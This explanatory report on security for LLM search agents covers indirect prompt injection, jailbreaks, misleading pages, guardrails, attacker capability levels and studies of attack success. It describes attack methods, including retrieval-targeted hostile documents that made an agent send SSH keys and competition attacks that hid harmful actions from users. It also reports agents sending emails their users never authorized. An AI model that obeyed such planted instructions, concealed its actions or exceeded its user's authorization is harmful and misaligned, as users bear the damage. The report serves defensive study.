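# Prompt injection and guardrail bypass in LLM search agents

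## How a search agent works and what its guardrails are

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text piece by piece, basing each piece on the text before it. A search agent is an LLM that issues search queries, reads the results and writes an answer from them. Examples include ChatGPT with web search and "deep research" products, which spend several minutes on a question and return a long report with citations. Developers add guardrails to these systems, which are any measures meant to keep a system within its developer's safety rules and its user's wishes.

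Those guardrails can fail because of a web page's author or because of the user. The page's author can plant an instruction that the agent follows against its user's wishes, an attack called indirect prompt injection, or can mislead the agent with false or slanted claims. The user can get a model with search to help with requests that the same model would refuse in plain chat. Both failures arise from how a search agent assembles the text it works from.

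### One request, step by step

A user might make a harmless request such as "compare three air purifiers and email me the choice." The model cannot browse the web or send email on its own. It runs inside software called the scaffold, which controls when the model searches, what text it receives and how many rounds it gets. The scaffold first assembles the model's input. This begins with the developer's instructions, such as what the assistant is for and how it should cite sources, along with a tool specification for each tool, a structured description that allows the model to call it. In this example, the agent has two tools, one for searching and one for sending email. The user's request follows.

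The model first outputs a few lines of reasoning about needing current machines with independent test results, followed by a query such as "bedroom air purifier comparison test". The scaffold passes the query to a search engine, adds the returned list of titles, addresses and short extracts to the end of the input, and runs the model again. This time the model outputs a request to open one of the listed pages. (OpenAI's developer guide *Web search* treats searching, opening a page and finding a passage within a page as separate actions.) The scaffold adds the page text to the end of the input too, including the test results and anything else the extraction software kept, such as a manufacturer's blurb or readers' comments.

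Suppose the page includes a warning that replacement filters can eventually cost more than the machine. The user never mentioned filters, but the model now writes a second query about filter prices, and the scaffold adds those results too. The model then has enough information, so it writes the comparison, picks a purifier and calls the email tool with the text of the message.

Each run of the model starts from a single input. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (system, developer, user, assistant or tool). The messages become a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a tool returns something, the application appends it as a new message and runs the model again, repeating this until the model marks its turn as finished. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and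 colleagues, 2025) describes a research system that also puts the model's queries and the search results in one running text, with written markers where each begins and ends.

The model receives a developer's rule and a sentence from a shopping page as tokens in the same sequence, with no separate channel for instructions. Labels mark which is which, but they only work if the model has been trained to treat text differently according to its label.

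Zhan and colleagues give this input a compact notation. At step t, the model receives the context

C_t = (instructions, request, earlier reasoning, earlier queries, retrieved documents)

The step number t counts calls to the model. The developer writes the instructions and the user writes the request, and neither changes during the run. The earlier reasoning, earlier queries and retrieved documents include everything of each kind from steps 1 to t − 1, so all three are empty at step 1. At each step the model produces either new reasoning with a new query or a final answer. If it produces a query, the search tool's results are added to the context for step t + 1. If it produces a final answer, the run ends. A run with T outputs therefore contains T − 1 retrievals, and T = 1 means that the model answered without searching.

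The purifier request takes four steps if a request to open a page counts as a query: a search, a page, a second search, and the answer. C_3, the context from which the model writes its query about filter prices, holds the instructions, the nine-word request, two rounds of reasoning, two queries, a result list and a full page. (The notation describes searching only. The call to the email tool would need one more kind of output.)

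The notation is useful for thinking about security because each part has a different author. The developer writes the instructions, the user writes the request, and the model writes its own reasoning and queries. Strangers write the documents, which quickly become most of the context. In a typical experimental set-up, with five results per search and up to 2,000 tokens of each page, one search can add 10,000 tokens to a context with a nine-word request.

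The documents also affect the other parts. The agent searched for filter prices only because of something on the first page, so whoever wrote that page influenced what it looked up next. In *Security of Deep Research Agents*, a survey of attacks and defences, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe this dependence as the special feature of planning in such systems: what the agent has already read determines its later queries, so retrieved text can steer the research.

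Unlike in the notation, the context in a real system cannot grow forever. OpenAI's guide gives a limit of 128,000 tokens for web search, even for models that accept more. In long ChatGPT conversations, the software drops some text, preferring to keep the newest and most relevant. The user may not know which parts remain in the context.

### Three scaffolds

The purifier agent chose when to search, but not every system leaves that to the model. *SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a separate project from Zhan and colleagues' despite the name, tested three common designs, and the settings it used show roughly how they differ.

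| Scaffold | Who writes the query | Searches allowed in Dong and colleagues' tests | What happens to the purifier request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed search step | The user; the software forwards the request word for word | One, always | The search engine receives the whole sentence, "email me" included, and the model answers from the first results |
| Search as an optional tool | The model | None to three | The model searches for tests, then for filter prices, or answers from memory |
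| Deep research | A planning step that splits the question into parts | Up to three rounds of two queries | Noise, cleaning power and running costs each get their own search before a report comes out |

In the first design, the model does not decide whether to search. The results are in its input before it generates any text, even if the question didn't call for a search. In the second, the scaffold cuts off access to the tool once the model has used up its budget, which forces it to answer. The deep research scaffold has a separate "reflection" step after each round that checks whether the material is sufficient. If it isn't, the system runs another round with revised questions. Otherwise, a final step uses all the material to write the report.

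Commercial products are divided in much the same way. One of OpenAI's developer interfaces always searches before answering, while the newer one lets the model decide whether to search. For long reports, OpenAI recommends a high effort setting on its reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. Microsoft documents a fast mode that sends the user's words straight to the search tool without planning.

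The experimental version of deep research is smaller than the commercial ones. It can issue at most six queries, whereas Luo and colleagues put the usual range at tens to hundreds of retrieval rounds per session. They split the work into four stages: retrieval, planning, evidence integration (deciding what to believe and how to settle conflicts between sources) and report writing. They separate retrieval from evidence integration because fetching a bad page and believing it are different failures, since an agent can open a dubious purifier review and still give it no weight.

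### Curated collections and the open web

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is an older and simpler technique than the search agent. The software fetches documents that match a question, usually in one round, and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. The documents typically come from a collection that the system's developer maintains, such as a company's manuals or a set of medical guidelines. A retailer could build a purifier adviser this way from its own product sheets.

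For security, the developer's control over the sources matters more than the number of search rounds. Some RAG systems search their collection repeatedly, with queries the model writes itself, but the developer still knows what the collection contains. As Dong and colleagues point out, that developer can inspect the documents, trace a bad answer to its source and delete the source. An agent on the open web gets pages that anyone may have written, ranked by a search company's private method, and the pages change from day to day. Its developer can neither check them beforehand nor take them down. An attacker needs some way into the collection to put a false claim in the retailer's product sheets, but to put one before a web-searching agent, they may only need to publish a page that ranks or comment on one that already does.

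The literature does not always distinguish the two settings. Zhan and colleagues call their system a search agent, and it does run a search agent's loop, but it searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia from 2018. Dong and colleagues reserve the term for systems that use an outside search service. This difference matters when comparing their results, because Zhan and colleagues' agent never retrieved a live page, which they list as a limitation.

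Dong and colleagues roughly measured how often ordinary web searches return unreliable pages when nobody is attacking. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model write a question for each of 1,000 fictional personas, then collected up to ten top Google results per question, for a total of 8,933 pages. The same model classified 380 of them (4.3%), or about one for every two or three questions, as probable content farms, which are sites that publish shallow articles stuffed with keywords in order to rank well. This is at best a rough estimate, because a model both wrote the questions and classified the pages. It also leaves out other kinds of unreliable page, such as paid placements and pages on reputable sites that contain mistakes.

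The user sees little of this process. An answer displays its citations, but OpenAI notes that the model often consults more URLs than it cites.

### The guardrails and where each one acts

Five kinds of guardrail recur across these systems, and they sit at different points of the loop.

Refusal training builds a guardrail into the model itself. Developers reward the model for turning down harmful requests or, increasingly, for giving only the safe part of an answer, such as legal background or a less dangerous alternative. A search agent has more chances to refuse than a chat model, which has only one. It can decline the request at the outset, decline to write a particular query, or decline to write up what it found. Even so, Zhan and colleagues found in most of their tests that a model gave harmful answers more often as a search agent than without search. Refusal training doesn't help with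 the purifier request because the user asked for nothing harmful, and the user's question is usually harmless when a hostile page hijacks an agent.

The model itself can also rank instructions by source, which addresses the problem that everything arrives in one sequence. OpenAI puts root rules first, and neither developers nor users can override them. Next come the company's system-level rules, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, and finally guidelines, which are defaults that context alone can override. Tool output and text quoted by a user have no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction grants it. The agent should therefore use a page's noise measurements as information but not follow any commands on the page. The ranking does not help the agent detect false information, such as a made-up noise figure. The ranking describes intended behavior, and OpenAI writes that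 its production models do not yet fully reflect the specification.

Filters run outside the model. An input filter, often a second and cheaper model, screens retrieved text before the agent receives it, and an output filter screens what the agent is about to send or show. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes automated systems that scan for injection attempts and block them in real time, but the company is sceptical of relying on input filters alone. According to its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective attacks it encounters have come to resemble the tricks people play on each other, so detecting them amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Output filters, as Luo and colleagues note, assume that the harm is visible in the final text, so they can miss a recommendation for the wrong purifier, which looks just like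 a recommendation for the right one.

Limits on tools restrict what the agent can reach and what it can do. A developer using OpenAI's search tool can restrict it to up to 100 named domains, block up to 100, or turn off live access so that it returns only stored copies of pages. OpenAI also advises developers to search the public web and look up private records in separate requests. The reason for such limits is that an attacker needs both a way to influence the agent (a "source", in security engineering) and a capability that does damage when misused (a "sink"). In the purifier case, any retrieved page could be the source, and the email tool is the obvious sink. Luo and colleagues observe that most deep research agents only read, though recent products have begun to add actions such as sending email. Each of these actions adds a sink. A developer might allow the email tool to send only to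 the user's own address, so that a hijacked agent could still send a bad message, but only to the user.

User confirmation comes last, after the model calls a tool but before the scaffold carries out the call. The *Model Spec* gives sending an email as an example of an action that is hard or impossible to reverse, and OpenAI says it often designs agents to ask before they send one or complete a purchase. A related mechanism called Safe Url checks whether information the agent learned in the conversation is about to go to a third party. If so, it either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the step and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI applies Safe Url to links and to the searches and page visits of its Deep Research product, because a query or web address can carry private data to an outsider (exfiltration).

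Asking the user to confirm an action catches only the problems that the user can recognize on the screen. A user who sees the draft email would probably notice a strange recipient or an unrequested attachment. But an email to the right address that recommends the wrong purifier would go through, because checking the recommendation would mean reading the pages that the user had asked the agent to read.

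## Prompt injection, jailbreaks and misleading content: what separates them

A search agent may recommend the wrong purifier because it followed an instruction on a web page (prompt injection) or because it relied on a false claim there (misleading content). The user receives the same email in both cases. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get help that the model is forbidden to give. These three attacks can be distinguished by who attacks, who is harmed, whether the text that causes the harm is an instruction or a claim, and whether the attack violates the developer's safety policy or the user's intent. The safety policy limits what the model may help anyone do.

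In an indirect prompt injection, a third party places an instruction in content the agent reads, to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get a model to give help that its safety rules forbid. A misleading page is retrieved content that distorts the agent's answer with false, slanted or promotional claims but contains no instruction to the agent.

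| | Indirect prompt injection | Jailbreak | Misleading page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | A third party | The user | A third party, or nobody if the mistake is honest |
| Who bears the harm | Usually the user | Usually people outside the conversation | The user, and competitors of whatever the page promotes |
| Instruction or claim | Instruction | Instruction (the user's own request) | Claim |
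| Rule broken | The user's intent | The developer's safety policy | The user's intent, which was to get a sound answer |

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), uses the same first two questions in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. It observes that a third party carries out an indirect injection, which often harms the person using the system. It sorts the damage into lost availability (the agent stops working properly), lost integrity (the agent gives wrong answers or takes wrong actions) and lost privacy.

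### How the names arose

On September 11, 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which he asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate text containing a command. The model followed the command instead of translating it, even when Goodside's instructions warned that the text might contain such tricks. The next day, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) proposed calling the problem "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection.

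Programs use SQL to send commands to databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text straight into a command, the visitor can type SQL that the database then executes. This attack is called SQL injection, and the standard fix is to send the command and the text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Willison hoped for a language model with the same two inputs, but added that one OpenAI model already had them and still obeyed commands placed in the data. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison admitted knowing how to prevent SQL injection but not prompt injection. By April 2023, Willison thought separating the inputs would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the architectures of the time.

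In those first cases the attacker was the person typing. One victim was a recruitment start-up whose Twitter bot used GPT-3 to answer any tweet about remote work. Soon after its release, strangers got the bot to post nonsense and a threat to overthrow the president.

In February 2023, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form, in which someone other than the user prompts the model. The researchers built mock applications on OpenAI models and also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, on pages stored on their own computer so that no hostile text went onto the public web. In one test, a page instructed the chatbot to find out the user's real name but left it to come up with the conversation. When a researcher playing the user asked about the weather, the chatbot answered, made small talk about the user's work, and eventually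 offered a link containing the user's name.

Greshake and colleagues also noticed that Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a known jailbreak, but complied with similar text when it came from a web page. The same wording can therefore be used by a user against the developer or by a third party against the user. Under the definitions above, the second use is an injection, regardless of the technique.

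Other writers distinguish the terms differently. Willison (2024), in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, complained that people often said "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. Willison's definitions, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, require an injection to involve an application that combines its developer's trusted text with untrusted text, whereas a jailbreak attacks the model's own safety filters. Willison had earlier objected, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, that NIST treated jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. NIST's 2025 edition still discusses jailbreaks under "direct prompt injection". Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, count a jailbreak as an injection only if the user's text impersonates a more trusted source, such as the developer.

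Willison's test works well for a translation program but is less useful for a search agent. A search agent's input always combines the developer's text, the user's request and the retrieved pages, so the fact that texts were joined doesn't distinguish the attacks. The four questions depend on people and purposes instead, which raises other problems.

### Five hard cases

A third party's instruction is not an injection if the user would welcome it. For example, a review site may advise readers to check the price of replacement filters before they buy. A user who never asked about filters would still be glad that the agent followed this advice. "What its user did not ask" therefore has to mean what the user would not want, or else every useful tip on the web would count as an attack.

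The same text can be harmless for one user and a problem for another, depending on what each user requested. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested this with an email assistant and 4,200 pairs of professional emails. Some users asked the assistant to reply and confirm receipt, while others asked only for a summary. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B sent a reply in over 97% of cases when the user had authorized one, and in about half of cases when the user had not.

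In another of their experiments, the agent overstepped without any attacker. A colleague forwarded an email thread with two requests. The user had authorized one but not the other, which was to send a message to an outsider. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user said explicitly that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. The colleague was not trying to subvert anything, so this is not an injection either, even when the agent sends an email the user never approved.

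**A shop page that asks AI readers to recommend it** is an indirect prompt injection with a commercial motive. The user wanted the best purifier, but the shop wants the agent to choose on other grounds. Luo and colleagues cite experiments by Nestaas and colleagues in which instructions on web pages changed the recommendations of LLM search systems. Sellers face a prisoner's dilemma because each gains by manipulating the results whatever the others do, but all of them are worse off once everyone does it.

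Sellers can also write for AI systems honestly. "Generative engine optimization" is the practice of writing pages so that AI answers feature them, much as search engine optimization aims at search rankings. Luo and colleagues describe a continuum from legitimate optimization to manipulation. A clear table of specifications helps the buyer, and unsupported superlatives slant the answer, but a request addressed to the AI is an instruction. The hardest cases are claims that work like instructions. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The claim of approval is not an instruction, but if it is false, it may still get the refund paid.

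A page that contains a false review but no instruction is misleading content, which the instruction ranking described earlier does not catch. For this reason, Luo and colleagues argue that the security of research agents is more than a special case of prompt injection. An injection makes an agent treat data as an instruction, but a research agent draws conclusions from data, so bad data is enough to mislead it. True but distracting evidence can also lower an agent's accuracy.

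Suppose instead that the reviewer tested a faulty machine and reported the result in good faith. The same text would still mislead the agent and do the same harm, but there would be no attacker. Whether a page is misleading depends on its effect, while whether it is an injection depends partly on its author's intent. Someone who sees only the page often cannot tell whether its author lied or made a mistake.

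In what Greshake and colleagues call a user-driven injection, a user copies text from an attacker's website into the chat without noticing that it contains an instruction. The instruction arrives in a message labelled as the user's, so a system that relies only on labels will treat it as the user's wish. By the four questions it is still an indirect injection, because a third party wrote it to make the model act against the user. If a user deliberately pastes in a jailbreak from a forum, a third party also wrote the text, but the user is the attacker. The classification depends on whose purpose the text serves, which the model cannot observe directly.

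**A harmful request answered from accurate public pages.** A user asks for dangerous help, and the agent assembles an answer from public pages. The pages contain no instructions to the agent and no false claims, so even a perfect filter on retrieved content would let them through. This case belongs with jailbreaks because the user is the attacker, other people bear the harm, and the answer violates the developer's policy. The term fits poorly if "jailbreak" implies a trick, as it does in Willison's usage, because a plain request may be enough. Luo and colleagues list disguised requests separately from refusals that weaken when developers train a model to search, though both involve a user who submits harmful requests.

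The asker's purpose also matters. A nurse and a poisoner can ask the same question about a lethal dose, and the developer's policy may allow an answer to one but not the other. Answering the nurse may breach the policy even though the nurse has not attacked the system.

### Who can reach the agent, and where

The four questions don't cover how the attacker reaches the agent. Luo and colleagues sort attackers by what they can do, from C0 (no attacker) to C6 (control of a supplier). They applied levels C0 to C5 to 34 studies of search and research agents and related systems, and some studies fall under more than one level.

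| Level | What the attacker can do | How it might affect the purifier search | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Nothing, since there is no attacker | The agent cites a test that does not exist | 1 |
| C1 | Publish pages | A manufacturer sets up a fake comparison site | 23 |
| C2 | Edit pages that other people run | Someone adds a comment to a popular forum thread | 3 |
| C3 | Control places in the search results | A compromised search service inserts a page | 2 |
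| C4 | Submit requests | The user asks for forbidden help | 5 |
| C5 | Watch queries or network traffic | An observer infers that the user has asthma | 2 |
| C6 | Control a supplier of tools or data | A page-fetching service alters what it returns | 0 |

Luo and colleagues rank the levels from weakest to strongest, but the ranking is only rough. An observer at C5 can't change any of the agent's input, even though a publisher at C1 can. They conclude that the type of access matters more than its strength, because editing one page that agents already retrieve works better than publishing many new ones.

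The levels also don't match the three definitions one to one. Someone who can publish, edit or insert a page can put either an instruction or a false claim on it. Jailbreaks are at C4. The observer at C5 attacks by reading what the agent's queries reveal, which falls outside all three classes because the observer supplies no text. In one study that Luo and colleagues review, agents that performed better at research tended to put more context in their queries and so leaked more.

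An attacker's knowledge matters as well as their access. Research on poisoning RAG collections often assumes that the attacker knows the question and can inspect the retrieval software. On the open web, an attacker usually doesn't know the user's queries or the agent's model and prompts. Luo and colleagues want studies to report the attacker's access and knowledge, because success rates can't be compared otherwise.

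They also mark five trust boundaries, the points where text or influence passes between parties that should not automatically trust each other:

- B1 lies between the user and the agent. Jailbreaks enter here.
- B2 lies between the agent and the search engines and pages it uses. It is the widest boundary and the most studied.
- B3 covers the places in the result list, which advertisers or a compromised service may fill, and the outsiders who can see the queries.
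- B4 is inside the system, between what the agent has read and what it decides to look up next. Where several agents work together, it also covers the tasks and memory they share.
- B5 lies between the finished report and whoever relies on it, whether a person or another agent.

A false noise figure enters at B2, may prompt new searches at B4 and reaches the buyer at B5. The term "misleading page" covers the whole route, but each point needs a different check. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) makes this objection to sorting threats by type, arguing that names such as "injection" and "jailbreak" don't identify which component a designer should protect. They also don't indicate when the harm will appear. A hostile document that an agent finds today may end up in its long-term memory and affect an unrelated conversation weeks later.

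The row for C6 is empty because none of the work on search agents that Luo and colleagues collected covers hostile suppliers. Chu's survey, which includes agents of every kind, lists seven peer-reviewed papers on the security of MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools. So researchers have begun to study hostile suppliers, but not in that collection.

### Two views of injection

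Researchers and companies disagree about what kind of failure an injection is. One view is that the system fails to separate instructions from data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A CV is data, but if it contains an order to approve the candidate, the model may follow it. This can happen because a language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data, unlike a database, which can keep them apart by processing commands and stored text differently.

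David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with special permissions that an outsider tricks into using them on the outsider's behalf. Developers can fix this flaw in ordinary software, but David C doubts that they can fix it in language models, because training a model to favor its instructions, or marking which text is data, only adds a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that inherently lacks one.

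Ye and colleagues looked for this failure inside the models. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the labels for five roles, including user and tool, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the role from the model's internal activity. Since the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the labels. Yet when the researchers gave models text that sounded like a user but was labeled as tool output, the probe's result mostly matched the style rather than the label, with scores for user text of 79% to 88% in three of the models. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the measured role confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

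On the other view, injection is closer to a con. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that early attacks could be as simple as adding a command to a Wikipedia article, and that as models became less vulnerable to these, attackers turned to the human-style tricks mentioned earlier. The company compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to or threaten the worker, and some will succeed, so a sensible employer caps refunds instead of relying on the worker to spot every lie.

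The two views imply different fixes. If the problem is a missing boundary, a model that truly had one would ignore every planted command, however well written, and any partial fix will keep failing against new wording. If the problem is deception, no single fix will end it, but better judgment should make attacks succeed less often, and limits on what the agent can do should reduce the harm when they succeed. OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a person does. David C also recommends limiting the damage, but as a substitute for a fix that may never come.

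In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about its AI browser, OpenAI had already compared injection to scams and said that it was unlikely ever to be fully solved. In Nolan (2025), *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, George Chalhoub of University College London said that injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions", and Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security wanted much clearer limits on whose instructions these systems should follow.

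Some of Ye and colleagues' results are hard to explain as persuasion, which needs a believable story. Injected text that imitated a trusted source worked about as often with absurd reasons (60%) as with plausible ones (63%). When the researchers kept the argument but removed the imitation, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. They had designed this attack to expose confusion about sources, so it shows that such confusion can be enough for an attack to succeed, but not that most real attacks depend on it.

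Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found cases that better fit the idea of a con. When they told an automated attacker to use only arguments, such as the harm that delay would cause, 79% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.2, but few succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6. They treat the result as suggestive, because the attacker often broke its rules and claimed that the user had agreed. Emails that falsely reported the user's earlier consent succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 96.7% of cases. In one such case, the model reasoned as if the user had stated the consent, when only the email had reported it. This case fits both views, because it involves both a lie about the facts and confusion about who is speaking.

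They mainly argue that separation would be the wrong goal even if it were possible. An agent that never lets outside content affect its actions would ignore even a genuine approval from the department head. They propose judging an action by its context, using a theory of privacy called contextual integrity. In this theory, the context consists of who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what type of information it is and under what conditions it may pass. An attacker succeeds by falsifying one of these details, for example with a made-up approval.

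This limits what any defense can achieve. Suppose an agent has the same information whether an approval is real or invented by an attacker. It must then act with the same probability, p, in both cases. It wrongly refuses the honest request with probability 1 − p and wrongly obeys the attacker with probability p, so the two error rates add to 1. An agent that stops nine in ten of these attacks therefore also refuses nine in ten of the matching honest requests.

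The proof applies only when the two situations are indistinguishable, and it does not show how often that happens. An agent that can verify the sender's identity, consult a reliable record or ask the user will face fewer such cases. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect the ambiguity to become more common as agents act with less supervision.

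## Instructions hidden in the pages an agent reads

An instruction on a web page can redirect a search agent only if four conditions hold in sequence. The agent's search has to retrieve the page, the scaffold has to put the instruction into the model's input, and the model has to treat it as a command. The agent then needs a way to carry out the command, which may be a tool or the answer it writes.

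Suppose a comment below a purifier review contains instructions for AI assistants to email their user's request to a stranger. If the search engine ranks the review fortieth, the agent will probably never open it. If the agent does open it, the extraction software may drop readers' comments, or the scaffold may keep only the first part of a long page. If the comment still reaches the model, the model may treat it as ordinary page text and continue comparing filters. If the model follows the instructions and calls the email tool, a scaffold that sends mail only to the user's own address will block the message. In each case the attack fails, and the user probably never learns about it.

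A person looking at a web page might not notice an instruction hidden in it, because a search agent's model works from extracted text, which can contain words that a browser does not display.

The fourth condition is easier to meet than the email example suggests. A command to favor one purifier takes effect through the answer alone, so an agent that can only search and write is still exposed. An agent that can only read can also leak information through its search queries and the URLs it requests.

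The chance that a request ends in harm is the product of four probabilities:

P(harm) = P(retrieved) × P(in input | retrieved) × P(obeyed | in input) × P(carried out | obeyed)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each factor assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. If any factor is zero, so is the product. Suppose that a hostile page appears in one of every 100 purifier requests, that the scaffold keeps the harmful passage half the time, that the model obeys it 3% of the time, and that nothing blocks the resulting action. The product is then 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.03 × 1 = 0.00015. The risk to a single user is low, but a service that handles a million such requests would carry out the harmful action about 150 times.

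Experimenters rarely measure all four factors. Most put the hostile text directly into the model's input and give the agent whatever tool the attack needs, which sets three of the factors to 1. Their success rates therefore measure only how often the model follows the hostile instructions. An attacker on the open web would succeed less often, and how much less depends mostly on how hard it is to get a page retrieved.

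### Getting the page retrieved

In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (USENIX Security 2026), Chang, Bao and colleagues call retrieval the hardest step of prompt injection and note that earlier studies often avoided it. They found that retrieval systems rarely return ordinary injected text when users ask natural questions.

This is partly because many of these systems use an embedding model, which turns each document into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software does the same with the user's question and returns the documents whose numbers are closest. A question about purifiers therefore brings up purifier reviews, while a command addressed to an AI assistant tends to rank low because it resembles few questions that anyone asks.

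Chang and colleagues then showed that an attacker can overcome this barrier. Searches returned their hostile documents almost every time, across 11 benchmarks and 8 open and commercial embedding models. The attacker needed only ordinary paid access to the embedding model, and the attack cost as little as $0.21 for each user question targeted. In an end-to-end test, a user asked for a summary of emails on frequently discussed topics. A single hostile email among them made a multi-agent system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o send out SSH keys (credentials for logging in to remote computers) in over 80% of trials. Several defenses failed to keep the hostile text out of the search results.

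These results apply most directly to collections that outsiders can add to, such as an email inbox. A web search engine may use more than an embedding model to rank pages, so a page that is almost always retrieved from a test collection won't necessarily rank high on Google. The attacker also has to anticipate the question, which is easier for common questions, or post a comment on a page that already ranks well.

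Deep research agents are more likely to encounter a hostile page because they read more pages. If each page independently has a probability q of being hostile, the chance of meeting at least one in n pages is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at one in a thousand, that chance is about 0.5% for an agent that reads five pages and about 9.5% for one that reads 100.

### A competition to hijack agents

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a public competition to measure how often models obey instructions hidden in the text they read. The security company Gray Swan AI ran the competition over three weeks, with a $40,000 prize pool and the cooperation of several AI developers and of government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded.

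The organizers wrote 41 scenarios. In 18 of them the agent used tools such as shopping, medical or home-automation software, in 15 it worked on computer code, and in 8 it operated a graphical interface through screenshots. Each scenario began partway through a conversation, when a user had made a harmless request and the agent was about to read outside material. The participant controlled a fixed part of that material. In one scenario, the user wanted to know about urgent emails, and the participant controlled part of a marketing email. The goal was to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user would miss the deadline.

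The harmful actions all resembled the agent's normal work. An assistant that sorts email routinely marks messages as read, so a harmful call to do so would not look strange on its own in a log.

Participants also had to conceal the attack, which counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and then gave the user a final answer with no sign of the injection or the action. Dziemian and colleagues added this condition because users tend to read only the final answer. Many products show the agent's tool calls, but few people will read through a long record of them. For most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had made the harmful call, and a language model scored the final answer against the scenario's criteria.

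The concealment rule lowers the success rates considerably. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model, took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the check on the final answer, for an overall success rate of 8.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant, had an overall rate of 0.5%, and only 24% of its harmful actions came with a clean answer. The agents therefore took harmful actions more often than the overall rates suggest, but in many of those cases the final answer would have given an attentive user a clue.

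Opus 4.5 had the best result, but half a percent of the roughly 12,000 attempts on it succeeded. Those successes, about 60 in all, covered 13 of the 37 scored scenarios (the other four belonged to a trial round). Participants succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in every scenario. For all the models, the number of successes rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts.

Rates also varied by setting: 2.5% in coding, 3.1% with graphical interfaces and 4.8% with other tools. The coding conversations came from real coding sessions, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest the models may have seen similar material in safety training.

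The researchers describe the rates as an upper bound on how often a single-turn attack works. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing anything, and they knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A stranger who posts a web page has neither advantage and must also get the agent to retrieve the page. But the rates may understate the danger because they are calculated from all attempts, including failed drafts by people still learning the task. A real attacker would discard those drafts and publish the version that worked. The agent also had only one turn, so participants could not try attacks that build up over a longer exchange.

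### Which models resist, and which attacks travel

The competition offers little evidence that more capable models are better at resisting attacks. Dziemian and colleagues compared attackers' success rate against each model with the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and found a correlation of −0.31. Higher-scoring models were slightly harder to attack, but with so few models, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

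Model families differed more clearly. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had notably lower rates than most others. Among Anthropic's models, the more capable ones had lower rates, with 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability. This is an inference from which models group together, because the competition did not vary training while holding everything else constant. Other evidence also suggests this.

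*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as terminal agents, which work by typing commands into a computer. The study placed 56 kinds of attack in the files and other material that an agent encounters during 40 realistic tasks. On average, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time as judged by a language model that read the records, and 15.4% of the time according to automatic checks. Rates for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. The correlation between a model's rate and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, was −0.28. No model openly refused more than 1% of the time, so when an attack failed, the agent usually carried on without warning the user that the material contained something hostile.

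Nguyen and colleagues gave every agent a shell, through which it could do almost anything inside its test environment, and did not require attacks to stay out of the final answer, so the higher average does not show that these agents were worse at recognizing commands. They also found that attacks succeeded more often against models that took more steps on ordinary tasks (a correlation of about 0.5). But for any given model, attacks succeeded no more often on longer tasks than on shorter ones, so the pattern may have more to do with some other trait of those models than with the length of the work.

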